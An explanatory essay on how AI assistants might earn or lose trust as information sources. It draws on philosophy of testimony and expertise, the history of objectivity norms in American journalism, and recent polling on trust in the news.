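# How AI assistants might gain or lose standing as trusted sources of information

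## What it means to trust a source, and when trust is deserved

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in conversation, using a language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text) and often web search. People ask them questions they once took to a newspaper, a reference book, a doctor or a well-informed friend. For example, someone with a new blood-pressure tablet might ask whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it, and a voter might ask what a ballot measure would do to property taxes. Neither can easily check the answer, because the patient knows no pharmacology and the voter asked to avoid reading the whole measure. Both have to decide whether to take the assistant's word. Whether assistants become trusted sources of information, as newspapers and broadcasters once were, depends on how millions of people make that decision.

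### Why everyone relies on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that taking somebody's word is usually the rational thing to do. He lists things he believes without holding the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needs its carburetor rebuilt. A person could get the evidence for one such belief, but nobody has the time, or often the ability, to get it for all of them. On Hardwig's account, these beliefs are still reasonable because the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to hold them. The believer's reasons are about that other person, and whether they have done the necessary inquiry, and add nothing to the case for the claim itself.

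Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the result was based on 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper.

Deference has limits, though. A chain of deference must end with someone who has the evidence. And a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test the argument. Where the experts are split, he advises laypeople to suspend belief or admit that their choice has no rational basis.

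### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. In the narrow sense needed for sources of information, trust is readiness to accept what a source says without checking it. A source is trustworthy if it has the qualities that make accepting its word reasonable (competence, honesty and care), whether or not anyone trusts it.

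In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill calls the wish for more trust a stupid aim, and points to the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The proper aim, she says, is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". She looks for competence, honesty and reliability, and has competent, honest friends whom she wouldn't trust to post a letter because they forget. Trust also depends on the job. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. By the same reasoning, an assistant might deserve trust when it summarises the text of a ballot measure but much less when it predicts the effect on taxes.

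It is also hard to tell from outside who trusts what. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people tell pollsters they distrust professions and industries whose services they keep using. She takes their behaviour as better evidence of trust than their words when they have alternatives, but using a service shows very little if there is no other choice.

### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

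A source has epistemic authority when people take its word as a reason to believe something, often in place of their own judgement. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) separates two things that this everyday notion combines: whether a listener believes the source is far better placed to know about a subject, and whether it really is. A charlatan may be believed without being better placed to know. The source's advantage also has to be large, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

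Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book set the terms of the current debate, makes a bold claim about how much an authority's word should count. If a listener conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to yield the truth than working the question out alone, she argues, the authority's belief should replace the listener's own reasons rather than be weighed with them. Philosophers call this preemption. The main argument for it concerns track records. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a listener 70%, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the authority is right about four times in five. A listener who always defers is right 90% of the time, but one who keeps their own view in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements is right only 80% of the time.

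Much there depends on the words "chosen at random", and critics dispute them. Listeners sometimes have a good reason that the authority lacks. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 would do, changed the route and gave no explanation. Bocheński obeyed, but nothing in the story suggests that the instructor knew his reasons. Katherine Dormandy considers cases where listener and authority agree. The authority's belief and an independent reason together support a claim better than the belief alone, so discarding the reason wastes evidence. Jennifer Lackey raises the more serious problem that people who grow up among white supremacists may conscientiously pick white supremacists as their authorities, and preemption then leaves them nothing with which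 to correct the mistake. Jäger replies, correctly, that such leaders are not real authorities, but concedes that this does not help the person choosing. In an earlier paper, *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016), Lackey concluded that people should neither always replace their reasons nor always add to them.

For AI assistants, the critics seem to be right. Suppose the patient who asked about ibuprofen has kidney disease and did not mention it. The answer cannot have taken the disease into account, so a patient who let it replace what they know about their own health would make a dangerous mistake. Wholesale deference makes sense when the user has nothing to add and has good evidence that the source is reliable on this sort of question. Jäger's position is close to this.

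### What stands behind an assistant's answer

Several stages shape an assistant's answer. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the process, the model stores a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*). The company then trains the model further on example dialogues and on ratings of its answers, which push it towards answers that raters prefer. When a question arrives, the product may run a web search and feed the results to the model. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The later stages can affect answers far more than their size suggests. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst,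 2026) traces the stock sentence in which models deny being conscious, and finds it almost absent from the vast original text but common in the small, hand-picked set of example dialogues.

This makes it hard to say where Hardwig's chain ends. Sometimes it ends with a pharmacologist whose article was in the training text or the search results. But when the answer is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact, there is no person at the end of the chain.

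Some philosophers doubt that an AI assistant's output is testimony at all. They argue that assertion is intentional speech, so a model without intentions asserts nothing. Jäger describes a related view, on which telling someone something includes assuring them that it is true and taking responsibility for defending it. When an assistant answers, no one clearly takes on that responsibility. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that even if the output is only "quasi-assertion", the mental states behind a statement may play no part in how listeners get knowledge from it. Passengers learn their gate from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer made the announcement. Marchal and colleagues likewise emphasize whether a system reliably tracks the truth. Zagzebski's theory is also compatible with this view, since even thermometers and GPS systems count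 as authorities in its basic sense, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Ordinary users already treat chatbot output as testimony, even though the question of whether it counts as testimony is unsettled. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people argue with chatbots and cite them in discussions, and that first-person language and built-in apologies encourage this. Part of the evidence is introspection, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits how companies design the products. For the patient with the ibuprofen, reliability matters most, and the loudspeaker reply seems good enough. The doubters' point still matters for deciding who is responsible when the answer is wrong.

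### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful than Hardwig about laypeople faced with two experts who disagree. Someone whose AI assistant contradicts the leaflet in the medicine box is in roughly that position. They cannot judge the subject matter, but they can look for five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, but users of AI assistants have only patchy track records to go on, along with plenty of arguments.

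A layperson usually cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, and so can judge the argument only by how it is made. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman allows that this is a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, but he warns that quickness and smoothness mislead, since well-coached witnesses have them too. An assistant can produce fluent reasons for nearly any answer within seconds, including a wrong one, so its polish is almost no help in judging whether the answer is right. A pointer to the clause of the ballot measure that supports the answer is more useful, because the voter can read it.

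Goldman's analysis shows why a second assistant's agreement may add little support to the first one's answer. The weight of a source's word is the ratio of how likely the source is to affirm a claim if it is true to how likely it is to affirm it if false. If a source affirms true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, which moves a listener from even odds to 80% confidence. A second source of the same quality, with independent errors, multiplies the odds by 4 again and brings confidence to about 94%. A second source that merely repeats the first multiplies the odds by 1, so confidence stays at 80%. O'Neill made this point about newspapers, where reading extra copies "lends no extra credibility". The same holds for any source that is just as likely to repeat the first when it is wrong as when it is right, even if it repeats it only some of the time. Rival assistants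 are trained on much of the same public text and may retrieve the same web pages, so their agreement falls somewhere between these cases, and the user cannot tell where. For a question about medicine, a pharmacist is therefore a better second opinion than another chatbot.

Doctors have degrees and licences to show that they have been assessed. The closest equivalent for an AI assistant is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Companies and outside testers publish these scores, which are evidence of how well an assistant answers the test questions, but not of how well it answers a user's own questions. Marchal and colleagues, among others, propose fuller standards.

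On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users of an assistant can easily find out which company makes it and what that company sells, but they mostly can't see the system prompt or the training, where a commercial interest would have its effect. Goldman adds that a bias common to a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to spot. A slant common to all the main assistants would likewise look to outsiders like consensus.

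The remaining evidence is a source's track record. Goldman argues that people who don't know a subject can still judge an expert's record in it, because some claims become easy to check later. Only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A person who keeps getting such things right must have knowledge that others lack. Users gather this kind of evidence about an assistant whenever a recipe works or a repair stops a leak. They get far less of it on the questions that opened this section. A bad drug interaction may be rare enough that a wrong answer does no visible harm, and a ballot measure's effect on taxes may take years to show and still be disputed. An assistant's success with leaking taps is poor evidence that it is right about drug interactions. Companies also keep replacing the model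 behind the product, so part of any user's record comes from a model no longer in use.

Goldman calls the overall picture "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that laypeople who try to settle such conflicts reliably reach better justified judgements.

### Deserved, brittle and dangerous trust

People can trust a source or not, and the source can deserve that trust or not, so there are four possible cases. A patient rightly trusts an assistant's correct statement of the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, a topic on which the assistant is nearly always right. A voter accepts a registration deadline that the assistant made up, and misses the real one. Another voter dismisses an accurate summary of a ballot measure because it is unwelcome. A parent won't give a newborn the dose an assistant suggests until the pharmacy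 confirms it, because the assistant often makes mistakes on such questions. The parent is right to hold off even if the dose turns out to be correct, because whether a source deserves trust depends on how reliable it is on that sort of question.

Trust in a source is deserved when it matches how reliable the source is on the question asked. Trust comes in degrees, and people can more easily judge how much to place in a source that is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

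Trust can also be brittle, so that a few bad events could destroy it, because little tested evidence supports it. Someone who has used an assistant happily for a year without checking a single answer has this kind of trust, even though the assistant may be excellent. When a fatal mistake is in the news, that user has no checked answers to weigh against it. O'Neill's example of the opposite is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back with no questions asked. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, and she has good evidence for trusting it.

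Dangerous trust is trust whose failure or abuse would harm many people at once, or would be hard to notice and undo. Trust can be fully deserved and still be dangerous. Suppose a million people ask whether two common medicines are safe together. If they ask thousands of different doctors, each of whom independently gets such questions wrong one time in a thousand, about a thousand people get a wrong answer. If they instead all ask one assistant that is wrong about one pair of medicines in a thousand and gives everybody the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers is the same. The assistant is as reliable as the doctors and deserves as much trust. But 999 times in a thousand nobody gets a wrong answer, and the remaining time all million people do, with no second doctor giving a different answer that might make them doubt it.

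## How objectivity became the rule in American journalism

The objectivity norm is a professional rule that requires American journalists to separate facts from values, report only the facts, and represent each leading side of a political controversy fairly. Through most of the nineteenth century, American newspapers openly served political parties, and newspaper editors had no national code requiring impartial news until 1923. Readers who once took the word of a political ally now rely on a stranger's promise to follow certain rules, and users of an AI assistant are in much the same position.

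### From printers for hire to party papers

In *The objectivity norm in American journalism* (2001), the sociologist Michael Schudson describes colonial printers as small tradesmen who printed what came to them and avoided controversy when they could. Benjamin Franklin defended this practice in his "Apology for Printers" of 1731, writing that printers cheerfully serve all contending writers who pay them well, and that truth will beat error if both get a fair hearing. He also insisted that contributions show good taste and avoid character assassination, so he was exercising editorial judgement while denying it. Schudson treats this neutrality as business prudence that spared printers the blame for what customers wrote. It did not guide reporting, since printers hardly gathered any news. Of 1,900 items sampled from Franklin's *Pennsylvania Gazette* between 1728 and 1765, only 34 touched on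 politics in Philadelphia or Pennsylvania.

As the quarrel with Britain intensified after 1765, neutrality began to cause newspapers more trouble than partisanship. Later, when a few papers in Philadelphia, New York and Boston tried to report both sides of the debate over ratifying the Constitution, supporters of the Constitution cancelled their subscriptions and forced the papers to give up.

For about a century after that, most papers backed a party. Editors took pride in fast, accurate news and saw no conflict between accuracy and partisan coverage. As late as the 1890s, a typical Republican paper called Republican rallies "monster meetings" and often left out the Democratic ones. Into the 1880s, Washington correspondents routinely supplemented their pay by clerking for the congressional committees they wrote about.

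The papers' partisanship was no secret, and Jack Fuller, in *News Values*, thinks most readers probably chose a paper for its slant. In *What Does "Trust in the Media" Mean?* (2022), Schudson argues that the phrase "trust in the media" would have made no sense to people at the time. They were comfortable with their own paper and saw no reason to trust the other party's.

Adolph Ochs's takeover of the *New York Times* in 1896 shows how far American journalism still was from making objectivity the rule. Popular histories quote his promise to give the news "impartially, without fear or favor", but according to Schudson they always leave out the next paragraph, in which Ochs committed himself to sound money, tariff reform, low taxes and limited government. That same year Ochs and his top editors marched in a parade for the Gold Democrats, a breakaway ticket.

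### Why the party press declined

The telegraph is a common explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Sending words by wire was expensive, which encouraged terse, factual prose, and the wire services had to sell the same story to papers of both parties. The journalism scholar Donald Shaw found some support for this in Wisconsin papers from 1852 to 1916. Bias in their campaign coverage dropped sharply between 1880 and 1884, as the share of wire stories rose from 47% to 89%. But Schudson points out that the share had already risen from zero to 47% between 1852 and 1880 with no fall in bias. The 1884 election was also unusual, because several prominent Republican papers abandoned their own candidate, James G. Blaine. And newspaper prose in 1900 was still long-winded and often sarcastic or sentimental, which is hard to explain if the telegraph had made it terse and factual.

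The commercial explanation has more support. As advertising grew, a newspaper owner who insulted half the town's voters risked losing customers. In 2001, however, Schudson thought nobody had justified this popular idea. He noted that the circulation leaders of the 1890s, William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World*, were stridently partisan.

Five years later the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) tested the idea in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*. In their model, an owner deciding whether to print a story that damages the owner's party weighs the profit from extra readers against the political harm. Suppose the story brings in C extra readers, each worth a in advertising and costing c to supply with a paper. The story's political value to the owner is rθ, where θ is negative if the story hurts the owner's side and r measures how much the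 owner cares. The owner gains by printing the story when C(a − c) + rθ is above zero, or equivalently when θ is above −C(a − c)/r.

As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 extra readers bring in one cent each, the owner will suppress any story whose political cost is more than $20. With 20,000 extra readers, the threshold rises to $200, and more damaging stories get printed. Bigger markets and cheaper newsprint should therefore make papers more informative. This prediction depends on the political reward for bias staying the same however many people read the paper. It is weaker for an owner who wants to sway voters, because that owner gains more from bias as circulation grows.

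The long trend fits the model. Gentzkow and colleagues found that, among dailies in 152 large cities, the share listed as independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920, or to 40% without the papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". When a city's population doubled, the independents' share of circulation there tended to rise by nearly seven percentage points. On that estimate, city growth accounts for about a third of the total rise. Gentzkow and colleagues presume that falling costs and growing advertising account for much of the rest.

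The timing fits the market-growth explanation less well. Between 1880 and 1910, circulation per head in these cities more than doubled and the independents' share of titles rose from 30% to 45%, but their share of circulation went from 53% to 52%. Their big gains in circulation share came in the 1870s, when readers were reacting to the scandals of President Grant's administration, and in the 1910s, when Progressive reformers were attacking party machines. If market growth had been the main cause, the gains should have been clearer in the thirty years in between.

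Gentzkow and colleagues also compared how newspapers covered two scandals that damaged Republicans. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, a congressman had used shares in a railroad construction company to bribe or reward other politicians. Of eight papers loyal to President Grant, four only alluded to the letter that exposed the congressman, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. Articles in the loyal papers used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times on average in their first two paragraphs. By the time of the Teapot Dome affair of 1922, which concerned leases of naval oil reserves to private companies, such language had almost disappeared, but some papers still suppressed news. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks after the story broke.

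In *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, the political scientists Hirano and Snyder (2024) found a similar lag across hundreds of newspapers. They searched digitised pages for coverage of each party's activities and politicians, and calculated the Republican share. Between 1884 and 1890, that share differed by an average of 26 percentage points between Republican and Democratic papers in the same state. The gap was still 15 points in the late 1910s and did not reach zero until the late 1970s. Differences in loaded language, such as charges of corruption, were small by 1950 or earlier, decades before the gap in coverage closed.

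Most of this decline remained unexplained even when Hirano and Snyder combined four variables, including population and the local balance between the parties. Population and wealth accounted for little of it, and the spread of radio and television showed no significant relationship with it. A county's population is only a rough measure of its advertising market, so the commercial explanation may be stronger than these results suggest. Government patronage doesn't explain the rest either. *Do Newspapers Serve the State?* found no evidence that the party in power affected the partisan make-up of the press, except in the South during Reconstruction. Commerce probably helped to end the party press, but the data do not support the claim that advertisers ended it alone.

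### How a habit became a moral rule

Schudson's main objection to the telegraph and the market as explanations is that, even if they fitted the data perfectly, they would not explain why objectivity became a moral rule. A common practice does not become a moral rule by itself. Most people like ice cream, but nobody thinks those who don't are failing in a duty. If costs and advertisers had already made impartial reporting inevitable, editors would not have needed to preach it. Something else must have led them to call it an obligation and to condemn colleagues who fell short.

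Schudson lists four conditions that encourage a group to state its habits as moral rules. The first is ceremony, because speakers at a funeral, an induction or an awards banquet have to say aloud what the group stands for. The second is contact or conflict with outsiders, which pushes members to define themselves against a rival group or to claim kinship with one they admire. The third is schooling, since an institution too large to train newcomers informally needs rules it can hand down. The fourth is supervision, because bosses want firm rules for subordinates, though they like to keep their own discretion. The first two conditions build solidarity, a central theme of the sociologist Émile Durkheim. The other two concern control, which Schudson associates with Max Weber.

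American journalism met all four conditions by the 1920s. Newsrooms had grown large, and editors needed a way to keep junior reporters in check. Journalism schools were training recruits from textbooks, and editors had formed a national association with annual meetings. If the objectivity rule helps editors control reporters, it should be looser where editors can't supervise them. Foreign correspondents, whom editors are rarely in a position to second-guess, do have more freedom to give their own judgement. In the 1930s publishers also used the norm against the newsroom union, asking how a reporter who joined it could be objective.

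The four conditions explain why journalists would want some moral rule, but not why they chose objectivity. Schudson admits this, and he explains the choice by the culture of the time. Science had enormous prestige. Reformers had spent decades attacking party loyalty and had changed how people voted. Until the 1890s, voters mostly took a ready-made ticket from a party worker and dropped it in the box. After the reform, they marked a state-printed ballot in private, choosing among candidates of all parties. A journalist who wanted to look modern and respectable in 1920 would naturally claim to be scientific and nonpartisan. The argument is persuasive but hard to test, and Schudson concedes that he cannot establish which features of American life mattered most.

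### Propaganda, press agents and the *Times* on Russia

Press agents alarmed journalists more than any other outsiders did. President Wilson's government had used public relations to win Americans' support for the First World War, and the methods stayed in use afterward. By 1920, one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington. Journalists told each other that press agents were behind half or more of the stories even in the *New York Times*. The editor Don Seitz had earlier sent newspaper publishers a list of 1,400 press agents and urged them not to print material from any of them. Such efforts failed, partly because the two occupations were so closely related. A sociologist surveyed some 600 public relations agents in the 1940s and found that three-quarters were former newspaper journalists.

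Walter Lippmann, the most influential advocate of objectivity, thought journalists could also mislead themselves. He had left the army in 1919 with serious doubts about wartime journalism, according to History News Network. For *A Test of the News* (Lippmann and Merz, 1920), he and a colleague, Charles Merz, then examined more than 3,000 articles about Russia that the *New York Times* had published between March 1917 and March 1920. They chose the *Times* for its influence and its reputation for accuracy. They checked its coverage against a few large events that nobody disputed by 1920, such as the survival of the Bolshevik government. This is close to the track-record test that Goldman recommends to laypeople, because later events had settled what was true.

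The *Times* did very badly. It had reported at least 91 times that the Bolsheviks were on the verge of collapse, and had described atrocities that never took place. Lippmann and Merz described the coverage as "seeing not what was, but what men wished to see". They mostly blamed the hopes and fears of reporters and editors. The study covered one newspaper on one subject, at a time of war and revolution, so it can't show how reliable the *Times* was on other subjects. But it did show that a paper with a good reputation could be badly wrong for three years without its readers being able to tell.

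This diagnosis shaped what Lippmann meant by objectivity. In *Objectivity In Journalism*, Streckfuss (1990) found that journalists rarely used the word before the late 1920s. Its early advocates had borrowed it from the social sciences, where it referred to a method. Lippmann wanted reporters trained in standards of evidence, who would give a statement no more credibility than it deserved. Streckfuss shows that the founders wanted strict procedures because they thought human judgement so unreliable, though critics often accuse objectivity of resting on a naive belief that people can be neutral. The founders were mostly political liberals who hoped that reliable facts would bring about social change.

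The new American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism at its first convention in 1923. Under the article on impartiality, "news reports should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". The canons, reproduced in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications* policy, allowed editorials to be partisan as long as they did not knowingly depart from the truth, but treated partisanship in the news columns as a breach of a fundamental principle. They didn't use the word "objective", and Streckfuss found it in none of the 19 codes of ethics collected in a 1925 book.

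By the time "objective" became a common word in newsrooms, it had lost most of the meaning Lippmann gave it. A 1935 textbook told reporters to write objectively by keeping themselves and their opinions out of their stories, because a paper's readers were likely to belong to all parties. Streckfuss connects this with a wave of mergers. The share of American cities with only one daily rose from about 55% in 1920 to 71.5% in 1930, and when a Republican and a Democratic paper merged, the editor needed a way of writing that suited both sets of readers. This need probably mattered more in small towns, since most of the large cities that Gentzkow and colleagues studied still had three or more dailies in 1920. Lippmann's method was also harder to teach than an inoffensive tone, and much more expensive to follow.

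### Why much of Europe took another path

Journalists in continental Europe took up the objectivity norm later and with less enthusiasm than Americans did. Schudson argues that several of the American pressures were weak or missing there. Public relations was a smaller business, so journalists had less need to set themselves apart from it. European civil services already had some independence from the parties, so reformers did not have to campaign against party politics to create it. European journalists also thought well of themselves, as literary figures and political thinkers, whereas American reporters felt like labourers who needed higher standing. Britain fell somewhere in between.

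The difference between American and European journalism showed in how reporters worked. Interviewing was common in America by the 1880s but still rare in Europe at the start of the First World War, and many Europeans thought it rude. The difference was still visible in a 1990s survey that Schudson cites. Only a sixth of American journalists whose main job was reporting or editing also wrote commentary, compared with about half in Britain and Italy and more than 60% in Germany.

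European journalists were no less professional, though they did not promise neutrality. *Objectivity, Professionalism, and Truth Seeking* (Anderson and Schudson, 2019) draws on the media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini, who define professionalism by journalists' control over their own work, their distinct norms and their commitment to public service. By that standard, journalists in Germany are as professional as those in the United States, even though German journalists see no contradiction between being independent and taking an active part in politics. A press can therefore hold itself to high standards while being open about its politics, and readers who know where a paper stands can take that into account.

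### Criticisms, and attempts to rebuild the norm

After watching newspaper reporters at work, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) that the practices they call objective serve largely to protect them. Reporters worry about deadlines, libel suits and angry editors, so they quote both sides and put contentious claims in quotation marks. They can then call the story objective whatever turns out to be true. For example, if a senator says a rival took bribes, a reporter can accurately quote the senator even if the charge is false.

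Newspapers of the period suggest that Tuchman was right about the practice. The journalist Carl Sessions Stepp compared ten metropolitan dailies from 1962–63 with the same papers from 1998–99. As Schudson reports, he found the older papers "naively trusting of government", with stories that often passed on a quasi-official view without naming any source. Presidents in that period lied about spy planes, the "missile gap" and Vietnam. A procedure that protects reporters can also help readers, just as a surgeon's checklist guards against lawsuits and prevents mistakes. Quotation marks at least tell the reader who is making the claim, but these benefits don't really answer the example of the senator.

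False balance, a related complaint, means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one, as when a reporter gives a vaccine researcher and someone with a debunked theory a paragraph each. This breaks Lippmann's rule because it gives one statement more credibility than it deserves. The norm as Schudson defines it requires reporters to treat the sides in a political controversy fairly, but not to treat a settled fact as controversial. But somebody has to decide which facts are settled. Most reporters are not experts, and quoting both sides spares them the decision. Fact-checkers do make such decisions and, as Anderson and Schudson note, often come under partisan pressure as a result. AI companies that write neutrality rules for their assistants also have to decide which facts are settled.

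Journalists had already begun to change how they worked by the time Tuchman published. Katherine Fink and Schudson sorted front-page stories from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Milwaukee Journal*. Conventional stories, which report who did what, when and where, fell from 85% of the total in 1955 to 79% in 1967, 60% in 1979, 51% in 1991 and 47% in 2003. The share of what they call contextual stories, which explain how and why something happened and often look back further than the previous day, rose from 9% to about half. Three papers, two of them among the most prestigious in the country, can't represent the whole American press, but the change in them was large and steady. Schudson observes that journalists kept defending their work as "objective" or "balanced" while changing what they meant by those words. These changes overlapped with the long fall in public trust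 in the news that began in the 1970s.

More recent critics object to journalists who claim authority on the ground that they have no position of their own. The press critic Jay Rosen calls this "the view from nowhere," a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He would rather journalists told readers their own perspective. Disclosure would help readers judge a reporter's interests and biases, which is one of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. But it would not show whether the story was right, and it could give readers who disagree with the reporter a reason to stop reading.

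In 2020 the reporter Wesley Lowery argued in the *New York Times* that mostly white editors had decided what counted as neutral, and called for "moral clarity" instead. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of the *Washington Post*, and Andrew Heyward, a former president of CBS News, interviewed more than 75 journalists and news executives for *Beyond Objectivity* (2023) and urged newsrooms to move past objectivity. Martin Baron, who later held Downie's job at the *Post*, defended it the same year. He argued that objectivity had never meant false balance or having no opinions, and that the public rightly expects it of judges and doctors. Anderson and Schudson describe a revised version, "objectivity 2.0", already used in fact-checking and analytical reporting, in which journalists say what they think is true and show why.

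Part of this disagreement is over the word "objectivity". Baron's definition is close to Lippmann's, and many who want to drop the term still want reporters to follow the evidence. The two sides disagree more seriously over whether reporters should keep their opinions private, and over who in a newsroom decides that a question is settled.

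## How far trust in the news has fallen, and why

Since 1972, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much "trust and confidence" they have in mass media such as newspapers, TV and radio "when it comes to reporting the ..." (quoted in Barrett Media, *Trust in Media Reaches New Lows in 2025, New Gallup Data Shows*, 2025). People can answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not very much" or "none at all", and Gallup counts the first two answers as trust.

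By this measure, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the news in the 1970s, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). Gallup next asked in 1997, when 53% did. Trust stayed just above half until 2004, when it fell to 44%, and it has not reached a majority since. It hit a record low of 28% in September 2025. A year later it had risen to 33%, according to the Axios article *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

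### Who stopped trusting the news

Republicans produced most of the recovery. Their trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50%.

| Gallup poll | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 31% | 12% | 27% | 54% |
| September 2025 | 28% | 8% | 27% | 51% |
| September 2026 | 33% | 22% | 31% | 50% |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the news shrank from 43 percentage points to 28 in twelve months. It had taken much longer to open. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans still trusted the news. After Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, Democrats' trust climbed, reaching 76% in 2018, while Republicans' stayed at 21% or below.

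Democrats' trust in the news has fallen 26 points since 2018. Republicans' trust was already much lower, so Democrats and independents account for most of the overall decline between 2018 and 2025. Describing distrust of the news as a Republican problem, as people often do, has been misleading for the past few years.

Age matters too, especially among Democrats. Gallup combined its polls from 2023 to 2025 and found that 69% of Democrats aged 65 and over trusted the news, compared with 38% of those under 30. In the early 2000s, trust was just above 50% in every age group. Among Republicans, trust was low at all ages, ranging from 6% to 17%.

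Trust in the news is also low outside the United States. In its *Digital News Report 2026*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford found that 37% of people across 48 markets trust most news, the lowest figure since 2015. The Institute has added many countries to its survey since then, so the figures are only roughly comparable. It also found that 45% of people prefer news without a point of view, while 22% prefer news that shares theirs. Many people, though less than half, still want the kind of impartial news that American publishers tried to provide a century ago.

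### What a poll answer measures

Gallup's September poll suggests that trust was recovering in 2026, but other polls from the same year make the picture less clear. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, also reports a recovery. In September, 62% of adults had "a lot" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% a year before. This rise was modest and occurred in both parties, whereas Gallup found no change among Democrats.

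Other polls found no recovery. In a June Gallup poll about 14 institutions, Americans' confidence in television news and newspapers was at historic lows, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), published by the conservative site NewsBusters. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that trust had fallen for most of the 48 major news outlets it covers.

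Poll results differ partly because pollsters set different thresholds for trust. Pew counts people with "some" trust, while Gallup's June question counts only those with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence. *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* (Radcliffe and Burton, 2026) discusses a poll with a similarly high threshold, in which public broadcasters ranked highest and no source of information scored above 27%. The claims "most Americans trust national news" and "hardly any Americans trust national news" may therefore describe people who hold the same opinion.

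Schudson has deeper doubts about these polls. He suspects that many people who answer them are cheering for their party rather than reporting how much they trust the news. If Republican leaders say the media are corrupt, a loyal Republican can back them up, without consequence, by telling a pollster "none at all". Pew's figures give this some support, because trust in national news organisations has moved faster than American newsrooms could have changed. It fell from 67% in March 2025 to 56% in September 2025, and then regained six points.

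There is experimental evidence of such cheering on other questions. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some respondents small payments for correct answers about matters such as unemployment, and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank considerably. Nobody can run quite the same test on trust, because there is no correct answer to pay for. But cheering can't fully explain the decline, because independents' trust has also fallen, from 55% to 31% since the late 1990s, and they have no party to cheer for, or at least a weaker attachment to one.

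Schudson also objects that "the media" is too vague to ask about. A Republican might think of CNN and a Democrat of Fox News, and both could distrust "the media" while trusting every outlet they use. The phrase also has a political history, since President Richard Nixon told his staff to say it instead of "the press". His speechwriter William Safire recalled that the new term sounded manipulative and that journalists hated it.

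A poll from October 2026 fits this suspicion. In the Medill Local News Initiative's *Alliance for Trust/Medill Trust Tracker* (2026), the research organisation NORC asked 1,057 adults about particular kinds of outlet. About 64% had at least some trust in local news outlets, 56% in major newspapers and 54% in network television. All three figures are far above Gallup's 33% for the mass media as a whole. The polls' answer options differ, so some of the gap again depends on which answers count as trust. Still, as O'Neill said of the schoolteacher and the minibus, people trust particular parties to do particular jobs, and Gallup's question is rather vague about both.

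Even the most famous evidence for a golden age of trust in the news is weak. The CBS anchorman Walter Cronkite's reputation as the most trusted man in America comes from a 1972 poll about politicians, Schudson explains, in which the pollsters included Cronkite for comparison. He scored 73%, ahead of "average senator" at 67% and Senator Edmund Muskie at 61%. In another poll two years later, he was less popular than several rival newsreaders.

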